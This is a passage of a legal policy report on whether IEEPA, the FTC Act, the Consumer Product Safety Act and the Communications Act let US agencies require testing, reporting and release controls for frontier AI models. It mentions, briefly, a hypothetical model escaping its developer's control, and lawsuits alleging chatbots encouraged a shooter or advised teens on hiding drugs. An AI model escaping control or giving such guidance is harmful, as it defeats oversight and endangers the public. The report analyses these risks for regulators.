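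This argument is weak. The act requires the threat to have a foreign source. Imported chips do not explain why one model is more dangerous than another, since the same chips can run a weather forecast. If an imported component were enough, almost any American product could count as a foreign threat. The chapter presents the idea only as something for the administration to explore.

A better argument is that the threat comes from the people who might misuse the model. If hackers in Russia use an American model to attack American hospitals, the threat comes from Russia, and the 2015 cyber emergency already covers it. This reasoning could support restrictions on foreign accounts. If the government added that foreign hackers would use American accounts, that would seem a better reason to check identities than to keep the model from everyone.

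The argument is harder to make if the danger comes from the model itself. A model that escaped its developer's control in California could cause damage worldwide, but the source of the threat would still be in California.

Judges seldom second-guess a president's decision that an emergency exists, so a developer who challenged that decision might lose even with the better reading of the statute. The developer would have a stronger defense in arguing that the statute requires a foreign interest. A subscription sale by a San Francisco company to a customer in Denver usually involves no foreign party. The government could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but shareholders do not normally own what the company sells.

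Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that people can use open-source software without a transaction, so restrictions on foreign investment don't cover it. A president relying on IEEPA would face much the same problem if a developer posted a model's weights online for anyone to download.

*Learning Resources v. Trump* suggests that, even where a foreign interest exists, judges will not read "regulate" in IEEPA to include a major, distinct power that the act never mentions.

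### What IEEPA can require under the five duties

1. **Report on training and test results.** IEEPA gives good support for reports on foreign customers' training runs, because it expressly allows the president to require information about foreign transactions. The 2024 proposal did not ask for safety test results. An American developer that trained a model for itself on its own servers would have had nothing to report.

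2. **Report incidents.** The president could probably require cloud companies to report attacks by their foreign customers. An accident inside an American developer's systems would usually be out of reach unless it involved a foreign person.

3. **Secure the model.** IEEPA lets the president freeze the assets of foreigners who steal American technology through cyber-espionage. He might also be able to block transfers of weights abroad, if the Berman Amendment does not protect them. Neither power would make a developer improve its own security.

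4. **Submit to outside testing before release.** The government could try to make testing a condition for foreign developers that want to sell in the United States, and has its best case against developers from adversary countries. The LawAI survey also suggests requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling abroad, but that would invite challenges under both the Berman Amendment and the tariff ruling.

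5. **Delay or stop release when ordered.** The president could block some models from adversary countries and might be able to cut off foreign users of an American model. IEEPA gives him no clear power to stop an American developer from releasing a model to Americans.

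## The FTC Act: enforcement against AI developers and the slow route to rules

The Federal Trade Commission Act covers an American developer's sales to Americans and does not require a foreign party or a declared emergency. Section 5 forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce," and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it against most for-profit companies. The FTC can already use this power against a single developer that misleads or harms consumers, but issuing a general rule for all developers takes years.

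### Deception and broken safety promises

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. An omission can also mislead. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out that the FTC does not have to prove that the company fooled a particular customer.

Sayyed (2026) treats it as settled that section 5 covers AI products, and lists four recent cases about exaggerated claims about what AI can do. One was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" and accepted an FTC order in January 2025. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a developer that advertises its model as safe already has a legal reason to test it.

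Suppose a developer publishes a policy stating that it tests every frontier model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, then releases a model without running the tests. That statement is a false express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The developer's best defense is to argue that this one was not, since someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may not care about weapons tests. But a hospital choosing a model might well have read the policy. The FTC built much of its privacy enforcement in the same way, by holding companies to their own privacy policies.

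The wording of the promise could decide the case. "We test every model" is a statement of fact, while "We aim to test every model" states an intention and is deceptive only if the developer did not intend to do so. A developer could also openly change its policy before the launch.

Deception law can also make a developer's voluntary commitments to the government enforceable if the developer repeats them to its customers. The commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 are one example. A promise in a private letter to officials would be a poor basis for a case because consumers never saw it. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) notes that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, pledged to regulate themselves, and argues that all of them fell short. The FTC appears to have brought no deception case over those pledges.

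Strict enforcement also gives developers a reason to promise less. State law partly offsets this. California's S.B. 53, for example, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which the FTC can then hold them to.

A dispute over the social media company Snap shows how much enforcement depends on who runs the FTC. In January 2025 the commission referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint is not public, but *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes lawsuits by three states from around the same time. The states alleged that Snap had called its My AI chatbot safe and age-appropriate, although it gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from parents. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented from the referral, writing that the complaint misread section 5 and conflicted with the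 First Amendment.

Even a developer that loses a deception case will usually pay no fine for a first violation. The usual result is an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company to repeat the conduct. If the company breaks the order, the fine can exceed $50,000 per violation. The Supreme Court also held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC could not recover money for consumers through its main power to sue in federal court.

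### Releasing a model with known dangerous abilities

Now suppose a developer promises nothing. Its own tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computers. The developer releases the model without safeguards, and criminals use it. The developer has made no false claim, so the FTC would probably have to call the release unfair. Under section 5(n), it would need to show that the practice:

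- causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- leaves consumers no reasonable way to avoid the injury
- does not bring benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the injury.

After a serious attack, the injury would be easy to show, and the criminals' involvement would not necessarily protect the developer. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the 2024 LawAI survey, notes that section 5 can reach a company whose product criminals foreseeably misuse. In its data-security cases, the FTC likewise pursued the companies that had left data exposed, even though hackers did the damage.

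To act before an attack, the FTC would have to show that injury was "likely." It has argued that a severe enough injury can make up for a low probability. The federal appeals court in Atlanta doubted this in a 2016 preliminary ruling in *LabMD v. FTC*, a case about a medical laboratory's data security. That doubt is a serious obstacle to using the Act against frontier AI developers, because the worst risks, such as an engineered pandemic, may be improbable for any one release.

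The second part of the test favors the FTC, since the hospital's patients never chose the model and could not have protected themselves. The third part is harder for the FTC because the developer would point to the millions of people who use the model for ordinary work. The FTC could reply that the unfair practice was releasing the model without safeguards, so the court should compare the injury with the cost of adding them. That reply is weaker if no safeguard works and the only alternative is to withhold the model, because consumers would then lose all its benefits.

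One useful FTC precedent is *International Harvester* (1984), in which the agency found that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors. A developer that hides a danger it found in testing is in a similar position, although a clear warning might satisfy the law without making the model any safer.

The other precedent involves AI. In December 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to look for shoplifters without taking reasonable precautions, such as testing its accuracy first. Employees had followed and accused innocent customers. The FTC called Rite Aid's conduct unfair, which supports the argument that deploying an untested AI system can itself violate section 5, although Rite Aid's customers had already suffered identifiable harm.

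The current commission is unlikely to extend these precedents to dangerous models. In 2024, the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented, and in December 2025 the commission he now leads set the order aside, objecting to liability based on a tool's potential misuse. Section 5(n) also bars the FTC from using public policy as its primary basis for finding a practice unfair, so the agency could not rely mainly on national security. The LawAI survey cites commentators who consider unfairness an "awkward tool" for risks such as weapons development.

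If a future commission wanted to block a release before launch, it could ask a federal judge for an injunction. The FTC Act allows this when the FTC has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC would have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win its unfairness case.

### Information orders and consent decrees

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to file "annual or special" reports, or to answer written questions about their business and practices, even if it does not suspect them of anything. In September 2025, the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, that offered chatbots people might use as companions. Among other things, it asked how they tested for negative effects, particularly on children, before and after deployment. The FTC could also ask frontier developers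 how they test for risks related to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Section 6(b) is in some ways a better basis for safety reporting than the Defense Production Act. It has no expiry date, and the FTC does not need to connect its questions to national defense. It also explicitly allows "annual" reports, which helps answer the objection that the 2023 reporting program was permanent. The FTC generally needs clearance from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, but there are few enough frontier developers that it could often stay under that number.

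The FTC must protect trade secrets in companies' responses to its information orders, so the public might see only a summary. Publishing that summary can also take a long time. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to describe partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and its staff published a report a year later. An information order also cannot require a developer to run a test.

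A consent decree is a settlement in which a company accepts specific duties, usually without admitting to breaking the law. Rite Aid, for example, accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores. It also had to delete images it had collected and algorithms built from them, and to test any similar system it used later. A frontier developer could accept comparable terms, such as outside audits or a delay before each release. The LawAI survey describes such settlements as a possible stopgap until a formal licensing system exists.

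The FTC can obtain these terms only from a company it has a credible case against, and the terms don't bind that company's competitors. If the company refuses to settle, any order the FTC imposes has to be specific. In 2018, the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it required a reasonable security program without specifying what the laboratory had to do. An order to "test adequately" might fail for the same reason, so the FTC would need to name the tests. A later commission can also cancel an order, as happened in the Rytr case.

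### Six stages to a binding rule

The FTC would need to issue a rule to bind every developer. For rules on unfair or deceptive practices, it must follow the Magnuson-Moss procedure (named after a 1975 statute), which is slower than notice-and-comment rulemaking.

Congress made the procedure slower still in 1980. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods during children's programs, and the Washington Post's editorial board warned that the agency would become "a great national nanny." Congress responded by restricting the FTC's powers, and the 1980 law added the advance notice and economic analyses described below.

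1. **Advance notice.** The FTC describes the practice that concerns it, its objectives and the alternatives it is considering. It asks for public comments and sends the notice to its oversight committees in Congress.

2. **Evidence that the practice is prevalent.** Before proposing a rule, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is widespread. It can rely on its past orders or on other information that shows a pattern. This would be awkward for a rule on testing, because many leading developers already test their models. The FTC might have to define the practice as *inadequate* testing and then show that it was common.

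3. **Proposed rule and preliminary regulatory analysis.** The FTC publishes the text. If it expects the rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to have certain other large effects, it must also analyze the likely benefits and costs of the rule and of the alternatives.

4. **Informal hearing.** Interested parties can present their views orally. If they dispute an important fact, they may be able to cross-examine witnesses. A presiding officer runs the hearing and recommends a decision on the disputed facts.

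5. **Final rule and final regulatory analysis.** The FTC must explain how prevalent the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, what the rule will do to the economy, and why it chose this version over the alternatives.

6. **Court review.** Opponents have 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal appeals court. The court must set it aside if the record lacks "substantial evidence" for it, or if the FTC wrongly refused cross-examination that was needed to settle an important fact.

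The best estimate of how long this process takes comes from *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (2015), in which administrative law professor Jeffrey Lubbers calculated an average of 5.57 years. Some recent rules have been faster. The FTC finished a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies in about 26 months, but that rule faced little opposition.

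### How the click-to-cancel rule failed

The FTC's click-to-cancel rule would have required companies to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. The commission published its advance notice in October 2019 and finished the rule in October 2024.

When the FTC proposed the rule's text, it estimated that the rule would cost less than $100 million a year, so it did not write a preliminary regulatory analysis. The presiding officer at the hearing later found that the cost would be higher. The FTC included a final analysis with the finished rule but still did not publish a preliminary one.

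Businesses and trade associations sued. On July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply with the main requirements, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the entire rule in *Custom Communications v. FTC*, undoing nearly six years of the FTC's work. The FTC argued that its final analysis was sufficient, but the court held that without a preliminary analysis, companies had lost the chance to criticize the FTC's comparison of alternatives before it settled on one. The judges did not rule that the policy itself was unlawful.

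A rule on frontier AI testing could easily cost more than $100 million a year once the FTC counted delayed releases, so the commission should assume from the start that it needs the preliminary analysis. Developers would also have the money and the motive to look for any other step the commission missed.

### Why the FTC's other rulemaking power is doubtful

The FTC has tried to avoid the Magnuson-Moss procedure. In April 2024, it issued a rule banning nearly all non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining or starting a rival business. It described these agreements as an unfair method of *competition*, a separate offense under section 5 to which the procedure does not apply. It used ordinary notice and comment, relying on section 6(g), which lets the commission make rules to carry out the FTC Act.

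The FTC could similarly argue that skipping safety tests is an unfair method of competition, because it can let an AI developer reach the market before its more careful rivals.

In August 2024, however, a federal judge in Texas set aside the non-compete ban nationwide in *Ryan LLC v. FTC*. The judge held that section 6(g) is a housekeeping provision that does not authorize rules about how companies must behave. A federal judge in Pennsylvania had accepted the FTC's reading of section 6(g) a month earlier. The FTC's best precedent is a 1973 appeals court decision, *National Petroleum Refiners v. FTC*, which upheld a rule requiring octane ratings on gasoline pumps.

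In September 2025, the FTC dropped its appeal, so no higher court settled the disagreement. Ferguson said at the time that the FTC would "leave the legislating" to Congress and the states (ACLU 2026). A future commission could try again to make rules under section 6(g), but opponents could sue in Texas and would raise the major questions doctrine. The slower procedure is safer for a rule as contentious as mandatory AI testing.

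### A timetable for mandatory testing

The Magnuson-Moss statute lets the FTC include requirements in its rules to prevent unfair or deceptive practices. Under a plausible reading, the FTC could define releasing an inadequately tested frontier model as an unfair practice and require outside testing to prevent it. The FTC would still have to show that the practice meets every part of the unfairness test.

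If the commission published an advance notice in January 2027 and moved at the pace of one of its earlier rules, it would follow roughly this timetable.

| Stage | At the pace of the impersonation rule | At the pace of the click-to-cancel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Proposed rule | Late 2027 | Mid-2030 |
| Informal hearing | Spring 2028 | Spring 2031 |
| Final rule | March 2029 | Early 2032 |
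| Court decision | 2030, if a lawsuit took about a year | Autumn 2032 |

The faster timetable is optimistic, because frontier developers would fight a testing rule much harder than anyone fought the impersonation rule. It would produce a final rule about two months after the next president takes office in January 2029, so new commissioners could abandon the rule just before it was finished. On either timetable, a rule that listed particular tests would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. The FTC could instead require developers to follow a testing process and update the tests, but this vaguer rule would be harder to enforce.

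### The 2026 proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that alter their systems' answers. A policy statement is a form of guidance, which is quicker to issue than a rule but weaker. President Trump had requested it in Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which was aimed mainly at state AI laws.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes AI companies have claimed, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give users what they ask for. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its users. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology do not count as deception. A company can protect itself by disclosing the goal, but a sentence buried in its terms of service may not be enough.

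The FTC cites Colorado's law as its example of a state law that encourages such steering. The original act required AI companies to guard against discrimination. In May 2026, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law, which the FTC says could still make companies liable when their customers use AI to discriminate. The FTC argues that a company might change its system's answers to avoid that liability, and that doing so without telling users would be deceptive even if state law required the change. The FTC (2026) says such a law is "impliedly preempted," meaning federal law displaces it, to the extent the two conflict.

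Moriarty, a former adviser to FTC chair Lina Khan, finds the preemption argument weak because a company can obey both laws by changing its answers and disclosing the change. That leaves the FTC to argue that the Colorado law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes, a theory that Ferguson called "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. EPIC objects that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, which slightly overstates the point because binding federal regulations sometimes can too. But the law firm BCLP (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding form of agency guidance, so a court would have to find the conflict in section 5 itself.

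Other critics object on free speech grounds. The ACLU compares a developer's choices about what a model should say to a social media company's choices about which posts to allow, which the Supreme Court treated as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is convincing if a company advertised its model as neutral and secretly trained it not to be, but much less so if the FTC infers the promise of neutrality and then decides which answers are neutral.

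The proposal could affect safety work in two opposite ways. Some safeguards deliberately make a model less helpful. A developer that quietly trained its model to give vague answers about dangerous pathogens would be steering it away from what the user wanted. The ACLU notes that the proposal makes an exception for output that is "clearly and unequivocally" outside the First Amendment's protection, but much scientific information is protected speech. The developer's safest course would be to disclose the restriction prominently.

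A later commission could also use the same reasoning to demand more safety. Moriarty lists other things users might reasonably expect without being told, such as reasonable security for their data. The FTC could add that users expect a developer to have tested a powerful model for dangerous abilities. But in *International Harvester*, the commission rejected a similar argument from its staff, that selling a product implies it is basically safe. The commissioners answered that this would expand deception "virtually without limits" and relied on unfairness instead.

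The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. Comments closed on July 31, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. Even under a final statement, the commission would have to prove deception in each case.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The FTC proposed its statement on July 1, 2026, two days after losing its legal independence from the White House. For ninety years, presidents could remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

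In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he reasoned, the president must be able to dismiss the people who use it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause.

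The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the ruling as giving the president "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities." A president who wanted information about frontier models could now press the FTC to send section 6(b) orders and replace commissioners who refused. The next president could end the program as easily. There may also be nobody on the commission to object, since the FTC approved the July proposal by two votes to none and Moriarty notes that the commission no longer has any members from the other party.

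The ruling does not shorten the Magnuson-Moss procedure. Congress can still decide what steps an agency must take, and commissioners who follow the White House have to hold the same hearings and write the same analyses as independent commissioners. Repealing a finished rule would take the same procedure, though a president who disliked a testing rule could appoint commissioners who wouldn't enforce it.

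The ruling may also encourage challenges to the FTC's powers. Justice Gorsuch suggested in a separate opinion that Congress might never have given agencies such broad authority if it had known that presidents would control them. *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, calls that opinion a "litigation roadmap." A developer could use it to argue for a narrow reading of section 5, but no other justice joined it, and the text of the FTC Act has not changed.

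### The FTC Act and the five duties

The FTC is strongest at collecting information and at holding developers to claims they have already made. To do anything else, it must find a violation by a particular company or complete a long rulemaking.

| Duty | Without a new rule | With a Magnuson-Moss rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report on training and test results | Well supported: the FTC can order named developers to answer questions, even annually | Would add little |
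| Report incidents | The FTC can ask about past incidents, and a consent decree can require one company to report new ones promptly | Possible if the FTC shows that concealing incidents is a prevalent unfair or deceptive practice |
| Secure the model | The FTC can act against false security claims, or against poor security that harms consumers | Could set a general standard, but the FTC would have to connect stolen weights to consumer injury |
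| Submit to outside testing before release | Only as a term of a consent decree or a specific order | Legally plausible, but unlikely before 2029 and easy to challenge |
| Delay or stop release when ordered | The FTC cannot order this by itself in advance, but can ask a judge to block a release that would probably violate section 5 | Could forbid releasing untested models, though a power to approve each model would raise a major question |

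## The Consumer Product Safety Act and whether a model is a product

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees toys and smoke alarms, has more direct powers over dangerous products than the FTC. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) created the CPSC, required companies to report hazards to it immediately, and let it order recalls. These powers apply only to consumer products, and it is doubtful that a model is one.

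### The definition and three examples

The act defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof," that a company produces or distributes for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's "personal use, consumption or enjoyment." The definition covers use in homes, schools, recreation "or otherwise," so the place of use hardly matters. It excludes articles that companies do not "customarily" produce or distribute for consumers, as well as many goods covered by other laws, such as cars, aircraft, drugs and guns. In *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the Congressional Research Service still describes the definition as broad.

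A talking teddy bear with a built-in chatbot is clearly a consumer product, because it is a physical article for children. If the bear's answers come from a model on a remote server, the CPSC could argue that the model is a component part, since the bear cannot talk without it. The developer would respond that the model never leaves its data center. Either way, the CPSC could take action against the toy's manufacturer.

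A chatbot such as ChatGPT meets the consumer-use part of the definition, because millions of people use it at home for their own purposes. Free versions count as well as paid ones. It is unclear whether a chatbot is an "article," which the definition also requires.

A model sold only to businesses probably falls outside the act, even if software counts as an article, because consumers do not customarily buy or use the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected cybersecurity partners, is an example. The act could therefore cover a weaker version of a model but not the most capable one, unless a business customer built the stronger version into something for consumers.

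### Is software an "article"?

The act does not define "article," but much of its text is written for physical goods. CPSC inspectors may enter a "factory, warehouse, or establishment," and manufacturers of children's products must submit samples for testing. Every item on the act's list of exclusions is physical.

In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the same word, "articles," in a 1930 trade law means material things, which excludes electronic data. The case concerned digital models of teeth that a company had transmitted from Pakistan to Texas. The decision does not control the meaning of a different statute, but a developer would cite it.

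The CPSC could reply that Congress wrote a broad definition because it couldn't predict what companies would sell. The act also defines "manufactured" to include "produce," which is a natural word for making software. But a judge would not have to defer to the CPSC's reading. A chatbot also raises the objection that it is a service, because the customer sends questions to a computer the developer controls and never receives the software. A developer that publishes its weights gives people something to download, so the act may fit open models slightly better.

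In its own statements, the CPSC does not claim authority over standalone chatbots. Agency staff wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021) that no statute authorized the CPSC to regulate AI applications "specifically," but that its authority covered consumer products with AI "integrated into them." The commissioners had not reviewed or accepted that report. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC Digs In on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described a CPSC forum that year as a reminder that the agency has "the last say" on the safety of AI consumer products, and gave dishwashers, microwaves, refrigerators and vacuums as examples.

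The CPSC's authority over software inside a physical product is well established. In 2014, for instance, Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence them with a wave could stop them from sounding. Nest fixed the problem with a software update.

CPSC staff also noted that a product that learns or receives updates may differ from the version that passed a safety test, a practical problem that would apply to frontier models. Speakers at the forum warned that such changes would make it harder to work out what caused an accident.

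### What the chatbot lawsuits have decided

Courts have considered whether a chatbot is a product, but under state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product-liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling, and the company later settled. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) also reports that courts have refused to give chatbots the legal immunity that protects websites from liability for their users' posts.

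In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), however, a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring algorithm was not a product under New Jersey's product liability law. The algorithm helped judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and a mother sued after a released defendant allegedly killed her son.

More rulings are likely. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced on October 14. If any of these suits depends on whether ChatGPT is a product, the answer could vary by state.

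None of these rulings settles the federal definition. State courts and legislatures decide what "product" means in their own liability law, mainly to determine who should pay for an injury. In the federal act, the word "article" limits an agency's power, and violating the act can lead to prison. A federal judge could find the reasoning in *Garcia* persuasive but would not have to follow it.

Under the act, a company that obeys every CPSC rule can still be liable under state law, and a defendant cannot use the CPSC's failure to act as evidence that a product was safe.

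### Reporting hazards and ordering recalls

If a model counted as a consumer product, section 15(b) would require its developer to "immediately inform the Commission" after obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the model has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it "creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death." The duty applies even if no one has been injured, so a worrying test result on a released model could trigger it. The maximum fine is $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series of violations, before adjustments for inflation. A knowing and willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

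The CPSC can also order a company to answer questions in writing, but it must explain which "specific regulatory or enforcement function" the answers serve. It can issue rules requiring manufacturers to provide technical data about performance and safety. It can also buy a product at cost and test it.

To order a recall, the CPSC must normally hold a formal hearing and find that the product presents a substantial hazard. It can then order the company to stop distributing the product and to repair it, replace it or refund the price. While the case is pending, a judge can halt distribution for up to 30 days at a time. If the danger is imminent, the CPSC can go straight to court and ask for a recall. It does not have to compare costs and benefits in either case.

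A developer could comply with a recall order within minutes by switching off a chatbot on its own servers. A recall would achieve much less for a model with published weights, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies. Recall orders also could not prevent a model's first release, because the CPSC can issue them only for products already in distribution.

### What a mandatory standard would require

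The CPSC can issue a safety standard for a whole class of products, but the standard can contain only performance requirements and requirements for warnings or instructions. A performance requirement for a chatbot might be that it refuse a certain share of requests for help with poisons. The CPSC would have to publish preliminary and final analyses of costs and benefits, hear oral comments, and find that:

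1. the rule is reasonably necessary to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury
2. the rule is in the public interest
3. its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs
4. it is the least burdensome requirement that adequately reduces the risk
5. any voluntary standard that companies have already adopted for the same risk would not reduce it adequately, or too few companies would comply.

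A ban also requires a finding that no feasible standard would protect the public. Unlike a recall, a ban can cover a product that a company has not yet released.

A court can uphold a Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rule only if "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a CPSC standard on window-blind cords, partly because of errors in its cost-benefit analysis. The CPSC had records of children who had strangled on the cords, but it would have no comparable record for a pandemic that someone might engineer with a model's help.

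The CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if the voluntary one would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to comply. Developers could therefore avoid a CPSC rule, even after the agency had started drafting it, by agreeing on a testing standard that meets both conditions. This would carry some legal risk, because once the CPSC formally relies on a voluntary standard, a company must report any product that fails to meet it.

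A mandatory standard also covers only products manufactured after it takes effect. Models already on the market would be exempt unless a court treated each update as a new product. While the standard is in force, states generally cannot impose different requirements for the same risk, so a weak federal standard for chatbots could displace stricter state ones.

### Cyberattacks, weapons and people who never used the model

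Most CPSC cases involve a product that injures its owner or the owner's family. The worst harms from a frontier model would probably fall on strangers, such as hospital patients during a cyberattack. The act can cover these harms because its purpose is to protect "the public" and it defines a substantial hazard as one that threatens injury "to the public."

The act's definition of injury is more restrictive. The CPSC can act on a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. An attack that shut down ventilators would qualify, but one that emptied bank accounts would not. The act also bars the CPSC from regulating a risk that officials could sufficiently reduce under the Atomic Energy Act, which gives a developer an extra argument against regulation when the danger is that its model could help with nuclear weapons.

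The CPSC would also struggle to identify a defect in a model that does what a criminal asks. Under its regulations, a knife is not defective for being sharp, even though it can seriously injure someone, because it has to be sharp to work. A developer could argue the same about a model that finds software flaws, since defenders need that ability too. The CPSC would have a better case if the developer had installed a safeguard that didn't work. It could also rely on the duty to report an unreasonable risk of serious injury, which does not depend on a defect.

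OpenAI made a related argument in court after a woman sued it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI said it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

A CPSC standard can require warnings or set performance requirements. Warnings would not stop a user who intends to cause harm, and a performance requirement that limited which answers a model may give would raise free speech objections. The distinction in *Garcia* between defects in an app and the ideas it expresses would help the developer, because instructions for making a weapon look more like expressed ideas than like a defect.

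### The commission in 2025 and 2026

The CPSC is in a poor position to test these theories. It has five seats, and the act lets the president remove commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025, its three Democrats voted to keep staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, out of the agency's headquarters. Emails announcing that President Trump had fired the three commissioners followed later that day, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

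A federal judge in Maryland reinstated the three commissioners, but the Supreme Court let the removals take effect in July 2025 while the case continued. An appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026, three months after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the judge closed the case on November 30.

Another commissioner's departure in August 2025 left Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only member. The act usually requires three members for a quorum, and always at least two, so a new safety standard from Feldman alone would have invited a lawsuit. The commission regained its quorum on September 8, 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

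In 2025, the White House also proposed abolishing the CPSC as a separate agency and moving its work to the Department of Health and Human Services. That would take an act of Congress, and the CPSC was still operating separately in the fall of 2026.

In *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, former employees told Consumer Reports they feared CPSC was weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. CPSC disputes this, and in October 2026 it announced that its inspector general had recognized progress on longstanding management problems. But better management would not give it the staff to evaluate frontier models. Even before the cuts, then-chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric called it "a relatively small agency" in an interview reported in ETCentric's *CES* (2024). CPSC's AI strategy presents AI mainly as a tool for the agency's own work, such as spotting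 emerging hazards.

### The five duties for toys and chatbots

The act gives the Consumer Product Safety Commission power over AI toys but probably not over standalone chatbots. If a court accepted a chatbot as a consumer product, the act would be much more useful for reporting incidents and withdrawing a model than for checking it before release.

| Duty | AI toy | Chatbot, if a court accepted it as a consumer product |
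|---|---|---|
| Report on training and test results | The CPSC can require safety and technical data by rule | The same power would apply, but questions about unreleased models would be doubtful |
| Report incidents | The maker must immediately report a serious risk of injury | The same duty would apply, but not to purely financial harm or stolen data |
| Secure the model | Possible where poor security could injure someone, for instance if a hacker could control a moving toy | Weak, because a standard covers how a product performs, not how a company guards its weights |
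| Submit to outside testing before release | Already mandatory for children's products under existing safety rules, which mostly concern physical hazards | The CPSC would first need a safety standard, and could then require independent testing by rule |
| Delay or stop release when ordered | The CPSC can order a recall after a hearing, or ask a judge to act sooner | A recall could withdraw a released model, but blocking a release in advance would take a ban, which would probably raise a major question |

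## The Communications Act and the FCC's power over AI

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extensive power over telephone companies and broadcasters, but much less over the services people use through a network. Most people use frontier models this way, over the internet. Even so, the Trump administration has looked to the FCC for help with AI, mainly to displace state laws.

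### Telecommunications and information services

The act defines telecommunications as carrying information of the user's choosing between points the user selects, "without change in the form or content." A phone call is the standard example. Companies that sell this service to the public are common carriers under Title II of the act, and the FCC can regulate them closely, for instance by forbidding "unjust and unreasonable practices" and punishing carriers that misuse customer data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC in a dispute over fines against AT&T and Verizon for selling customers' location data, as Bode reported in Techdirt.

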